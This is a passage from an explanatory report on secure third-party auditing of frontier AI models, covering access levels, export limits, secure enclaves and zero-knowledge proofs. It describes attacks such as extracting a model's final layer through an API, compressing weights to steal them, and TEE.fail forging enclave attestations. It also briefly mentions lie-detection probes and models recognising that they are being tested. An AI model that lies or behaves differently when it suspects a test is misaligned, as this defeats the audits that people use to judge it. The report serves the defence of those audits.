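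*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the idea as a way to give the public, rather than auditors, access to AI systems. It proposed that developers offer "arm's length interactions" with the systems instead of releasing the software, so that people could use a system's safe abilities without getting the dangerous ones. Shevlane thought this would work best through cloud services, because users can modify or reverse-engineer software that runs on their own computers.

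*Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) applied the idea to outside researchers. Developers had begun to keep their best models closed, which limited misuse but made the models harder to check. Bucknall and Trager suggested "minimal sufficient access", meaning enough for the research and no more. According to Hurel and colleagues, Bucknall and Trager distinguished between sampling a model's outputs, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it, but found little clarity about which kind of access researchers needed most.

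### Three aspects of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, from January 2026, is more specific. It treats access to the model as one of three aspects, alongside information about the model and time to do the work. It combines them into three Access Levels, which grade what a developer provides. (The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit can support.)

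The paper matches its levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories promise outside auditors "appropriate" access. The Code mentions three possible standards for this but does not specify what access each one requires.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, raw reasoning, saved and helpful-only versions, safety filters on or off | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also full activations and output scores, and custom forms of fine-tuning |
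| Information | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, how well the safeguards perform | Also the methods behind the developer's own tests | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suits | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Still larger jumps, where the results decide whether to release |
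| EU standard | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Even level 1 requires more time than auditors had been getting. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones. But during a longer audit, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version the auditor never saw.

A developer can sometimes offer more of one aspect of access to make up for less of another. If it has little time for an audit, it could provide word probabilities, which let the auditor make a precise estimate from fewer samples. If it worries about revealing its training secrets, it could give more access to the model but less information about how it was trained. These substitutions don't always work. For example, an auditor with black-box access would struggle to find a hidden backdoor even with the complete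 training data.

The levels describe how deeply an auditor can look, not how much harm a stolen login could do. Level 1 already includes helpful-only versions of the model and the option to turn off safety filters, which is what a criminal would want most. Moving an auditor from level 3 down to level 1 protects the model's design but does much less to prevent misuse.

The paper describes level 2 as "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. This seems to conflict with Hurel and colleagues, who rate the ability to change a model, including by fine-tuning, as the most dangerous kind of access. Both views can be right if the auditor fine-tunes an isolated copy that never leaves the developer's machines, as Hurel and colleagues recommend.

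### What a model's output scores reveal

An interface that hides a model's weights can still leak some of them. To choose its next word, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, which is part of its weights, to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 words and word fragments, whereas hidden vectors typically have a few thousand numbers. The scores therefore follow a pattern that reveals the length of the hidden vector.

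A toy model has a vocabulary of four words and a hidden vector of two numbers. The table shows its matrix and its scores for three prompts.

| Word | Row of the matrix | Prompt A, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt B, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt C, hidden vector (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| bird | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| fish | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

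The score for "bird" on prompt A, for example, is 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4. An outsider sees the scores but not the matrix or the hidden vectors. They can notice that every score for C is the sum of the scores for A and B. The scores for any other prompt would also be some mix of the scores for A and B, such as twice A minus B. From this pattern, the outsider can conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers.

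The outsider can also put the scores for A and B side by side to form a matrix with the rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). This is the true matrix multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. The outsider cannot work out the unknown matrix from the scores alone, because a model with the outsider's matrix and suitably adjusted hidden vectors would give the same scores. Someone who also saw the hidden vectors could work out the true matrix exactly.

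Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to five OpenAI models through the ordinary customer interface (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). OpenAI gave permission and confirmed that the lengths were correct.

| Model | Length of hidden vector | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
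| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The costs marked as estimates are for matrices that the researchers chose not to extract, to keep those weights secure.

The attack used two seemingly harmless features. One showed customers the probabilities of the most likely next words, and the other let them make chosen words more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues suggested defences including banning the use of both features in the same query, limiting the number of such queries, and adding random noise to the scores. OpenAI and Google, whose model PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

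Customers had to piece together each full set of scores from many queries, but an auditor at level 3 would receive it directly. Carlini and colleagues found the length of the hidden vector in Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model, from slightly more than 2,048 full sets of scores. For babbage, whose hidden vector has the same length, they needed up to four million queries through the customer interface.

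The attack is a weak reason to refuse auditors the scores, because it recovers only the model's last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to other layers and no immediate practical use for the stolen one. But the attack shows why a developer should check combinations of features before giving an auditor a richer interface.

### Limits on how much data can leave

To steal the rest of the weights, a thief would have to break into the machines that hold them and then get the data out. An export limit caps the amount of data that can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they broke in. Anthropic uses export limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). That paper also recommends sending messages out only in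 response to incoming requests.

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If only 1 gigabyte can be copied out per day, copying the whole model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and by then it would probably be badly out of date.

A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that attackers could shrink a model 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. They tested the lower figure on a small model and think larger models may compress better. The last column of the table below uses their assumption that the developer has a fixed chance of noticing the theft each day, set here at 1% for illustration.

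| Compression | Data to copy | Days at 1 gigabyte per day | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 gigabytes | 2,000 | Practically zero |
| 16 times | 125 gigabytes | 125 | 28% |
| 100 times | 20 gigabytes | 20 | 82% |

A limit of 1 gigabyte per day is therefore much weaker than it appears. But an auditor who only reads text needs far less. At 10 megabytes per day, which is more than a million words of text, even the smallest copy in the table would take 2,000 days to extract. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text usually compresses much better than weights do, so a developer can tighten the limit further without holding back useful answers.

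A tight limit on data exports is harder on auditors who study a model's internals. In the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, one layer's activations for a single word or word fragment consist of 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. An auditor allowed 10 megabytes per day could export one layer's activations for only about 600 words or word fragments. Such an auditor would have to do the analysis on the developer's machines and export only the results.

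*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests having the most capable models send only a few bits at a time, which a weaker model then expands into full text. That might suit some customers, but it would be useless to an auditor who needs to read the strong model's own reasoning.

Export limits do almost nothing to protect short secrets. A one-page description of a training method is about 3 kilobytes, which would take less than half a minute to export even at a steady 10 megabytes per day. An unpublished finding, such as which attacks a safety monitor misses, may fit into one sentence. Any limit that allows the audit report through would also allow that sentence, and an auditor could remember it without exporting anything.

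*Expanding External Access* warns that auditors who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. To protect short secrets, a developer has to limit who learns them.

### Controls on people and logins

Auditors and inspectors in other industries already work under similar rules, and both *Expanding External Access* and the report by Hurel and colleagues borrow from them. Most of the drawbacks in the table appear in neither paper, but they follow from how the controls work.

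| Control | Failure it addresses | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Staged permissions, which start narrow and widen on request | A stolen login opens everything | Requests take time and show the developer where the auditor is looking |
| Expiring credentials | A login still works long after it should, as at AU10TIX | The auditor can't repeat a test later |
| Logging | Nobody notices misuse | The developer can see what the auditor tests |
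| On-site rooms | Files leave with the auditor | Travel, unfamiliar equipment and little privacy |
| Separated duties, such as one person running tests and another approving exports | One bribed or careless person can cause a leak alone | More staff, which a small auditor may not have |
| A liaison at the developer | Misunderstandings about the set-up, as in Irregular's tests | One employee can delay requests or steer the auditor away from colleagues |
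| Shared security standards | Each developer and auditor invent their own rules | Compliance costs, which weigh most on small auditors |

Separating duties is most useful against bribery. Suppose one in fifty people would accept a bribe. An attacker who needs to bribe one particular person has a 2% chance of success, but one who needs to bribe two has a 0.04% chance if the two decide independently. Colleagues can influence each other, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

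Expiring credentials can hinder re-checks, which were part of the system that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. A second team would need its own login and the same version of the model. *Expanding External Access* notes that outsiders can replicate a test only if the model stays available after newer versions replace it. A developer could close the first auditor's account on time and still keep the old version available for the second team.

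Logging creates the most serious conflict, because records that would reveal theft also show the developer the auditor's private test questions, and companies often won't commit to keeping those questions out of training data. The developer could also see which problem the auditor was close to finding.

One partial solution is to record how much data moves and when, but not what it contains. This would be enough to detect someone copying weights, though not someone taking a short secret. Another is to give the full logs to a security team that may not share them with the people who train the models, and to let the auditor see who has opened them. The auditor would still have to trust the developer to keep the two teams apart. Either way, the logs need protection from tampering. The intruder at DigiNotar, for example, altered some of the company's logs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing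 External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend logs that nobody can change afterwards.

Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site work the safest arrangement but called it unfeasible at the time. They worried mainly that, with no international body to set the rules, governments would see foreign inspectors as spies. They suggested voluntary visits in the meantime, and the embedded audits of 2026 closely resemble these. Those audits do not solve the international problem, because a developer can turn away an auditor it doesn't want.

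Hurel and colleagues make the developer alone responsible for every technical control. That makes sense for systems the developer runs, but it doesn't address attacks on the auditor's own equipment. In METR's incidents of March and May 2026, the weaknesses were on servers that no developer controlled. Two other recommendations in the report would help more against such attacks: checking the auditor's security before granting access, and setting joint standards for developers and auditors.

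The report also recommends that the whole industry agree on how developers grant, secure, monitor and revoke access. It does not propose a single shared facility, which, like a shared auditor, would make security cheaper but leaks larger. Shared standards avoid most of that danger. They would also save developers some of the staff time that new safeguards require, which *Expanding External Access* identifies as a serious obstacle in itself.

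### How much access is enough

"Minimal sufficient access" is useful advice only if someone knows how much access is sufficient. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in November 2026 with small detectors called probes. They ran each combination of access, number of queries and probe size 64 times.

Detection scores again run from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries |
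|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
| Catch a developer that substitutes the answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Little gain beyond about 100 queries per model |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Added 0.13 with the first visible layer, and very little after that | Added 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with one or more |

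The first result is unsurprising because unequal treatment shows up in a model's answers, so the auditor mostly needs enough of them. In the second task, the developer picks a plausible-looking substitute, so the auditor can't detect the substitution from the answer alone. A developer could therefore reasonably offer more queries instead of internal access for a fairness audit, but not for an audit meant to catch substitution. Even with full access, a score of 0.69 is far from reliable.

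The right amount of access for detecting lies also depended on the model. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on a model from Mistral and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for the Mistral model and 0.08 for Gemma. A rule that set the same level of access for every developer could be too strict for some models and too lax for others.

More access sometimes made the probes worse. They were tested on one kind of lie that was not in their training data, in which a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. The probes did best on these lies with a short summary of the word probabilities, and slightly worse when they were also given data from internal layers. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have learned details specific to the lies in their training data. An auditor with deep access could therefore put too much trust in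 a detector that works only on familiar lies.

The lie-detection experiment also suggests a way to provide internal access without revealing much. For each layer, the probes received only an average of the activations over the whole reply, reduced to 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, summaries of one layer for 3,000 replies come to about 1.5 megabytes, well within a limit of 10 megabytes per day. With that many replies and one layer, the probes scored 0.98 on the kind of lie they had been trained on. An interface that provided only these summaries would reveal much less about the weights than one that provided every hidden vector, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to calculate the summaries honestly or have some way to check them.

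Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together for each task. Someone first has to measure what each task needs, and the paper's method for this requires full access and known correct answers. A developer or a government institute could do this on older models, but the gap between Gemma and the Mistral model suggests the results might not carry over to newer models. Better detectors might also need less access than these experiments suggest.

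The method works only for a task defined in advance, because nobody can calculate the least access an auditor needs to find a problem nobody has thought of. For open-ended searches, granting access in stages, with a fast way to request more, is probably better than setting a fixed minimum. The auditor should be able to publish any refusals of these requests, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI.

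## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Structured access protects developers better than it protects auditors, because a developer can often read the tests that run on its machines. Bucknall and colleagues treat this as half of a "mutual privacy" problem, in which developers want to hide their models from auditors and auditors want to hide their tests from developers. They found that most proposals for deeper access dealt only with developers' privacy.

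They define the problem as mutual if the developer has private information that the auditor requires, and the auditor has private information that the developer requires.

| | Wants to hide (P) | Needs from the other side (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, training methods and data, details of its safeguards | Assurance that the auditor stays within agreed limits and has good security |
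| Auditor | Test questions, methods and scoring rules | Certainty about which version it is testing, word probabilities, internals, a version without safeguards |

The developer needs to know that the auditor is following the rules, but it does not really need to read the test questions. Watching everything the auditor does is the easiest way to check compliance. If the developer could check it some other way, the auditor could keep its questions private.

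Auditors have good reason to keep their tests secret from developers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence that about half had been trained on leaked test questions. Scoring rules can be sensitive too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that detected the official US emissions test from details such as speed and steering-wheel position, so that the cars' emission controls worked properly only during the test. Volkswagen could hardly have written this software without knowing the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would not need to detect a test, because it usually knows when an audit is happening and controls the model throughout.

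### How an enclave audit works

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

An audit then goes roughly as follows:

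1. **Agreement:** The developer and the auditor agree on the code that will run and on who will receive which results. They can exchange fake models and fake test questions to make sure that their code works together.
2. **Launch:** One side starts an enclave, often on a rented cloud machine. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. **Measurement:** As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
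4. **Hardware attestation:** The chip signs a statement containing these hashes. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. (The attestations in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo are something else, namely formal confirmations by the company.)
5. **Transfer:** The statement also includes a new public key. The developer uses it to encrypt the weights and the auditor uses it to encrypt the tests, so that only this enclave can open them.
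6. **Result:** Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the tests, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The signature proves only that the enclave is running software with a particular hash. To find out what the software does, someone has to read its source code, build the program from it and check that the hash matches. An auditor without the skills to do this can leave it to an expert it trusts.

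Both sides may need to keep some of their code secret, since the developer's code for running the model can reveal its architecture and the auditor's code can reveal how it scores the model's answers. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts. A program would then confirm that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

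This protects the tests from theft, but it does not prove that the developer isn't cheating in the hidden code. A developer could in principle use only approved arithmetic and still hide a routine that makes the model's answers safer whenever a prompt looks like a test.

### Trials from 2023 to 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with other people's sensitive data, has taken part in several of the main trials. In its early proposal, *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* (2023), an auditor would write code using fake data, and the model's owner would read and approve the code before running it on the real data. The owner would therefore see every question the auditor asks. EleutherAI, an AI research group, worked with OpenMined to demonstrate how outsiders could query a non-public training dataset.

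*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial that used an enclave. OpenMined ran it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used for AI. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. With everyone on a call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to create, approve and run the evaluation, including only 71 seconds of waiting for the computers.

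Neither organisation had a real secret at stake, and the auditor could see the model's whole architecture. The trial's main lesson was that most of the time went on human work rather than computation.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU. The paper tests Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The model had to be compressed to fit into the enclave's memory.

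| | Compressed model in the enclave | Compressed model, same number of processor cores, no enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, though it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU. The prices in the paper's table imply that audits in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running the model on a GPU. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. Compression also lowered the model's accuracy, so the audit measured a somewhat weaker model than the original.

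GPUs with enclaves avoid most of this penalty. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The trial used a platform from Tinfoil, which published the report and so has an interest in the results.

The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% when the testers also recorded the model's activations. The software normally generates text quickly by storing a sequence of instructions and replaying it on the GPU. The recording tool does not work during a replay, so the main processor has to send each instruction separately, and the enclave has to encrypt the traffic between the two chips.

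These percentages leave out the time added by the recording tool. In another set of timings from the same trial, a task took 0.445 seconds in normal use, 1.567 seconds in the slower mode with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. The tool added about 1.1 seconds and the enclave about 0.6. An auditor who wants white-box access to a large model would have to accept most of this delay even without an enclave.

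### The Gemini trial

In August 2026 Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Two auditors tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud, which ran on an Nvidia H100 and an Intel processor. AVERI used prompts about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The benchmark organisation MLCommons had never run these prompts on any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

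According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditors could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, make much the same claim for Google. The technical report by Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, is more cautious. It admits several weaknesses:

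- **Hidden code:** Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have taken too much work. The auditors therefore could not inspect all of it or check it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- **Unrepeatable builds:** The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot build an identical copy, because the process uses private signing keys.
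- **Google's role in verification:** Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

As a result, AVERI had to trust Google at points where the design was meant to make trust unnecessary. The trial was still a clear advance on 2024, because both sides had something real to lose. The report includes no scores, so readers learn little about the model from it. Its figure for the enclave's overhead, less than 5%, comes from Nvidia, not from a measurement during the trial.

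Larger models will be harder to test this way, because they need many chips working together. According to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about a model even if the messages are encrypted.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Enclaves require both sides to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, and lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In an audit, the developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes its weights without revealing them. The developer then runs the test and publishes the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

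A toy example shows how an auditor can check an answer without seeing the weights. Suppose a model has two secret weights, 3 and 4. It multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. The developer commits to each weight by raising 5 to that power, dividing by 23 and publishing the remainder:

- For the first weight, 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10.
- For the second weight, 5⁴ = 625, which leaves a remainder of 4.

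The auditor chooses the inputs 2 and 1. The developer gives the answer 10, because 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. To check this, the auditor makes two calculations:

- **From the commitments:** 10² × 4¹ = 400, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23.
- **From the answer:** 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, which also leaves a remainder of 9.

The remainders match, so the auditor accepts the answer. If the developer had claimed 11, the second remainder would have been 22. The check works because multiplying powers of 5 adds their exponents, just as the model adds its results.

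With such small numbers, the auditor could find the weights by trial and error, so real systems use enormous ones. The toy example also reveals the model's answers, which can expose the weights. If the auditor next chose the inputs 1 and 1, the developer would have to answer 7. The auditor could subtract this from 10 and learn that the first weight is 3. A full zero-knowledge proof can hide the individual answers and reveal only the final score.

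Two papers from 2024 applied such proofs to AI audits. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs*, South and colleagues used them to show that a model with hidden weights had achieved a stated result. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed ZkAudit, which can also prove facts about a model's training data. They demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than frontier language models.

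Bucknall and colleagues point out that both methods let the developer see the whole audit. The developer needs the questions to run the test and compute the proof. The proofs therefore protect the model but don't keep the audit private from the developer.

Cryptographic proofs are slow to produce. Llama-3.1-8B performs roughly eight billion multiplications for each token it generates, and a proof has to cover all of them. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that South and colleagues' proof method was "orders of magnitude slower" than their own, which uses an enclave. Their enclave would need about seven and a half hours to generate 50,000 tokens. A method 100 times slower would need about a month on similar equipment.

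Anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof without relying on a secret inside a chip. This lasting advantage has become more important as researchers have found ways to extract such secrets.

### TEE.fail and other attacks

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments, another term for enclaves. SecurityWeek reported that the attack requires physical access to the machine. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device cost less than $1,000 to build from ordinary electronic parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

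The attack affected the main kinds of enclave that AI audits use:

| Technology | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|
| Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines | Extracted cryptographic keys, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines |
| Nvidia's GPU enclaves | Used stolen attestation keys to run AI programs without protection while the machine still appeared to be protected |

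A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single stolen file because whoever has the key can sign a false statement about what a machine is running. The other side would find the signature valid and send its secrets to an unprotected machine.

The attack works because Intel's and AMD's chips encrypt memory predictably, so patterns in the data survive encryption. SC Media reported that neither company intends to issue a fix.

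Some earlier attacks worked through software. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. It also lists HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted data. Manufacturers can sometimes fix such flaws with an update. Attestations include the version of the chip's own software, so an auditor can refuse a machine that lacks the update. Requiring updates would not stop TEE.fail, which worked on fully updated machines.

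### When one side owns the machine

A guarded data centre is a reasonable defence against outsiders who would need physical access to the machine, but it does not stop the owner. In an AI audit, the owner may be one of the two parties that the enclave is supposed to protect from each other.

| Who controls the machine | What breaking the enclave would allow | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Read the auditor's tests or forge a result | Strong, because it wants a good score |
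| Auditor | Copy the model's weights | Usually weak, but a bribed employee could do it |
| Independent cloud company | Any of these | Weak, though a government or criminals might put pressure on its staff |

Google developed the model used in the Gemini trial, ran the cloud service and verified the attestation. TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel TDX, the technology the trial used. That is hard to reconcile with Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud provider could not recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory. They also say that breaking the guarantees would require the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer to collude, but TEE.fail suggests that a cloud provider might be able to break them alone, with cheap equipment.

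There is no evidence that Google tampered with the trial, and doing so would have been a large risk for little gain. The enclave protects the prompts from ordinary accidents, such as an automatic log that later ends up in training data. It protects less against deliberate cheating, because the auditor must still trust Google not to open its own servers, which is not very different from trusting it not to record the prompts.

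An independent host for the machine would help, but may be hard to find. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, so the largest cloud companies are not neutral about the leading developers. The developer and auditor could instead choose a smaller company, or inspect the machine together and seal it before the audit.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that anyone forging the result would have to break all of them. However, this makes the weights and the tests less safe, because a thief would need to break only one enclave to get them.

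Bucknall and colleagues mention a less technical option, in which a neutral intermediary sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This would work without special chips, but it would require the developer to give up some control and both sides to trust the same organisation.

### Limits of a verified result

Even a flawless enclave or proof confirms a result only for one exact set of weights. A developer could submit a well-behaved version for the audit and sell a different one. Schnabl and colleagues address this by recording the audit's result and the model's hash in a public log. When a customer later sends a prompt, a second enclave checks that it has loaded the same model and returns a signed statement linking the answer to the audit.

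This would require the developer to serve its customers from enclaves. Any change to the weights would also produce a new hash, so even a minor update would need a new audit or a rule for carrying over the old result. This approach would not cover a model that the developer uses only internally.

The agreed result can also leak secrets. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it can carry about nine bits, which is too little to steal a model's weights but enough to reveal how many layers it has. A dishonest auditor could write code that returns the layer count disguised as a score, and the enclave would release it. Separate results for all 500 questions could carry 500 bits, and full transcripts could carry far more. The developer therefore has to examine what the code calculates as well as how much data it outputs.

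Transcripts can leak the auditor's secrets too, since the model's answers often make the questions obvious. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves. This protected the questions, but Google could not check whether AVERI had judged the answers fairly.

Both tools work best when the two sides can define the whole calculation in advance. An auditor investigating an incident often doesn't know what to ask until they see the first results, and each new question may need new code and another approval. If each took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 trial, 40 follow-up questions would take everyone involved almost 19 hours. An auditor also cannot use an enclave to interview an engineer or discover that nobody reads a safety monitor's alerts. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring system would have been very hard to plan as a fixed calculation.

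Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs do not make a poor test more informative. If the questions are too easy, a verified score of 95% is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. The model can also still recognise that it is being tested, even when the questions are kept secret to stop the developer from training on them.

Secrecy can make a poor test harder to detect, because outside experts cannot examine the questions. Bucknall and colleagues take this objection seriously and suggest that an accreditation body could assess auditors without making their tests public. They also discuss the argument that developers can help auditors who share their methods. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would prefer to give auditors more information about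 the model, even if the auditors then have to rediscover some things the developer already knows.

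## Legal safeguards for developers, auditors and the public

Technical controls can limit what an auditor takes away, but the law is needed to make a developer admit an auditor it does not want, or to compensate people after a leak. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws about AI audits, the European Commission set rules for its own evaluations, and members of the US Congress proposed a licensing system.

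### Developers' secrets

A developer's first protection is its contract with the auditor. If the auditor breaks a promise of confidentiality, the developer can sue for its losses or ask a court to stop further disclosure. US trade-secret law gives it a similar right against people who never signed the contract, such as a rival that knowingly buys stolen material. Deliberate theft is also a federal crime, with a sentence of up to ten years, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. Carelessness doesn't count as theft, so if an auditor accidentally left confidential files on an open server, the developer would have to sue for breach of contract or negligence.

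Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities, and others involved in applying the Act, to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extends these duties to outside experts who evaluate models for the European Commission. The Commission must assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them and can dismiss experts who let those arrangements lapse. Article 78 probably does not cover private arrangements such as METR's work at Anthropic.

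California, by contrast, will require auditors to keep old records. Under a law signed in September and reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register from 2029. Registered auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, but the law doesn't require them to secure it or keep it confidential. An April 2025 draft included a confidentiality duty, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Licensed accountants have such a duty under their professional code, so the gap mainly affects specialist AI auditors. Discord's breach showed the danger of keeping files after they have served their purpose, and a ten-year archive of audit evidence would be a more valuable target.

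Amodei compared embedded auditors to bank supervisors, but US bank examiners face a criminal penalty that has no equivalent for private AI auditors. An examiner who reveals a bank's borrowers or their collateral without permission risks up to a year in prison, even if they gain nothing from it. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets they learned at work face the same maximum sentence and lose their jobs. The rule for federal employees covers staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation but not staff at METR, which is a private organization.

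A similar offence for AI auditors would deter them from disclosing confidential information in ways that fall short of theft, but it could also frighten them out of warning the public. A bank examiner can report alarming findings to a regulator with the power to act on them, while most AI auditors have no comparable body to tell.

### Lawsuits, account bans and lost access

Embedded auditors have the developer's permission, but many other testers use ordinary customer accounts, and terms of service commonly forbid what they need to do, such as bypassing safeguards. A developer could sue these testers for breach of contract, and might also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, or the copyright rule against breaking digital locks.

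The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law, but companies can still sue. The policy also may not cover research into problems such as racial bias. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI research of this kind from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms.

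*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows the developers' rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Since a criminal could pose as a researcher, the paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, or that suspended users get an independent appeal.

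*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed standard reports for the problems testers find, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for alerting every affected company. Telling a single developer may not be enough, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

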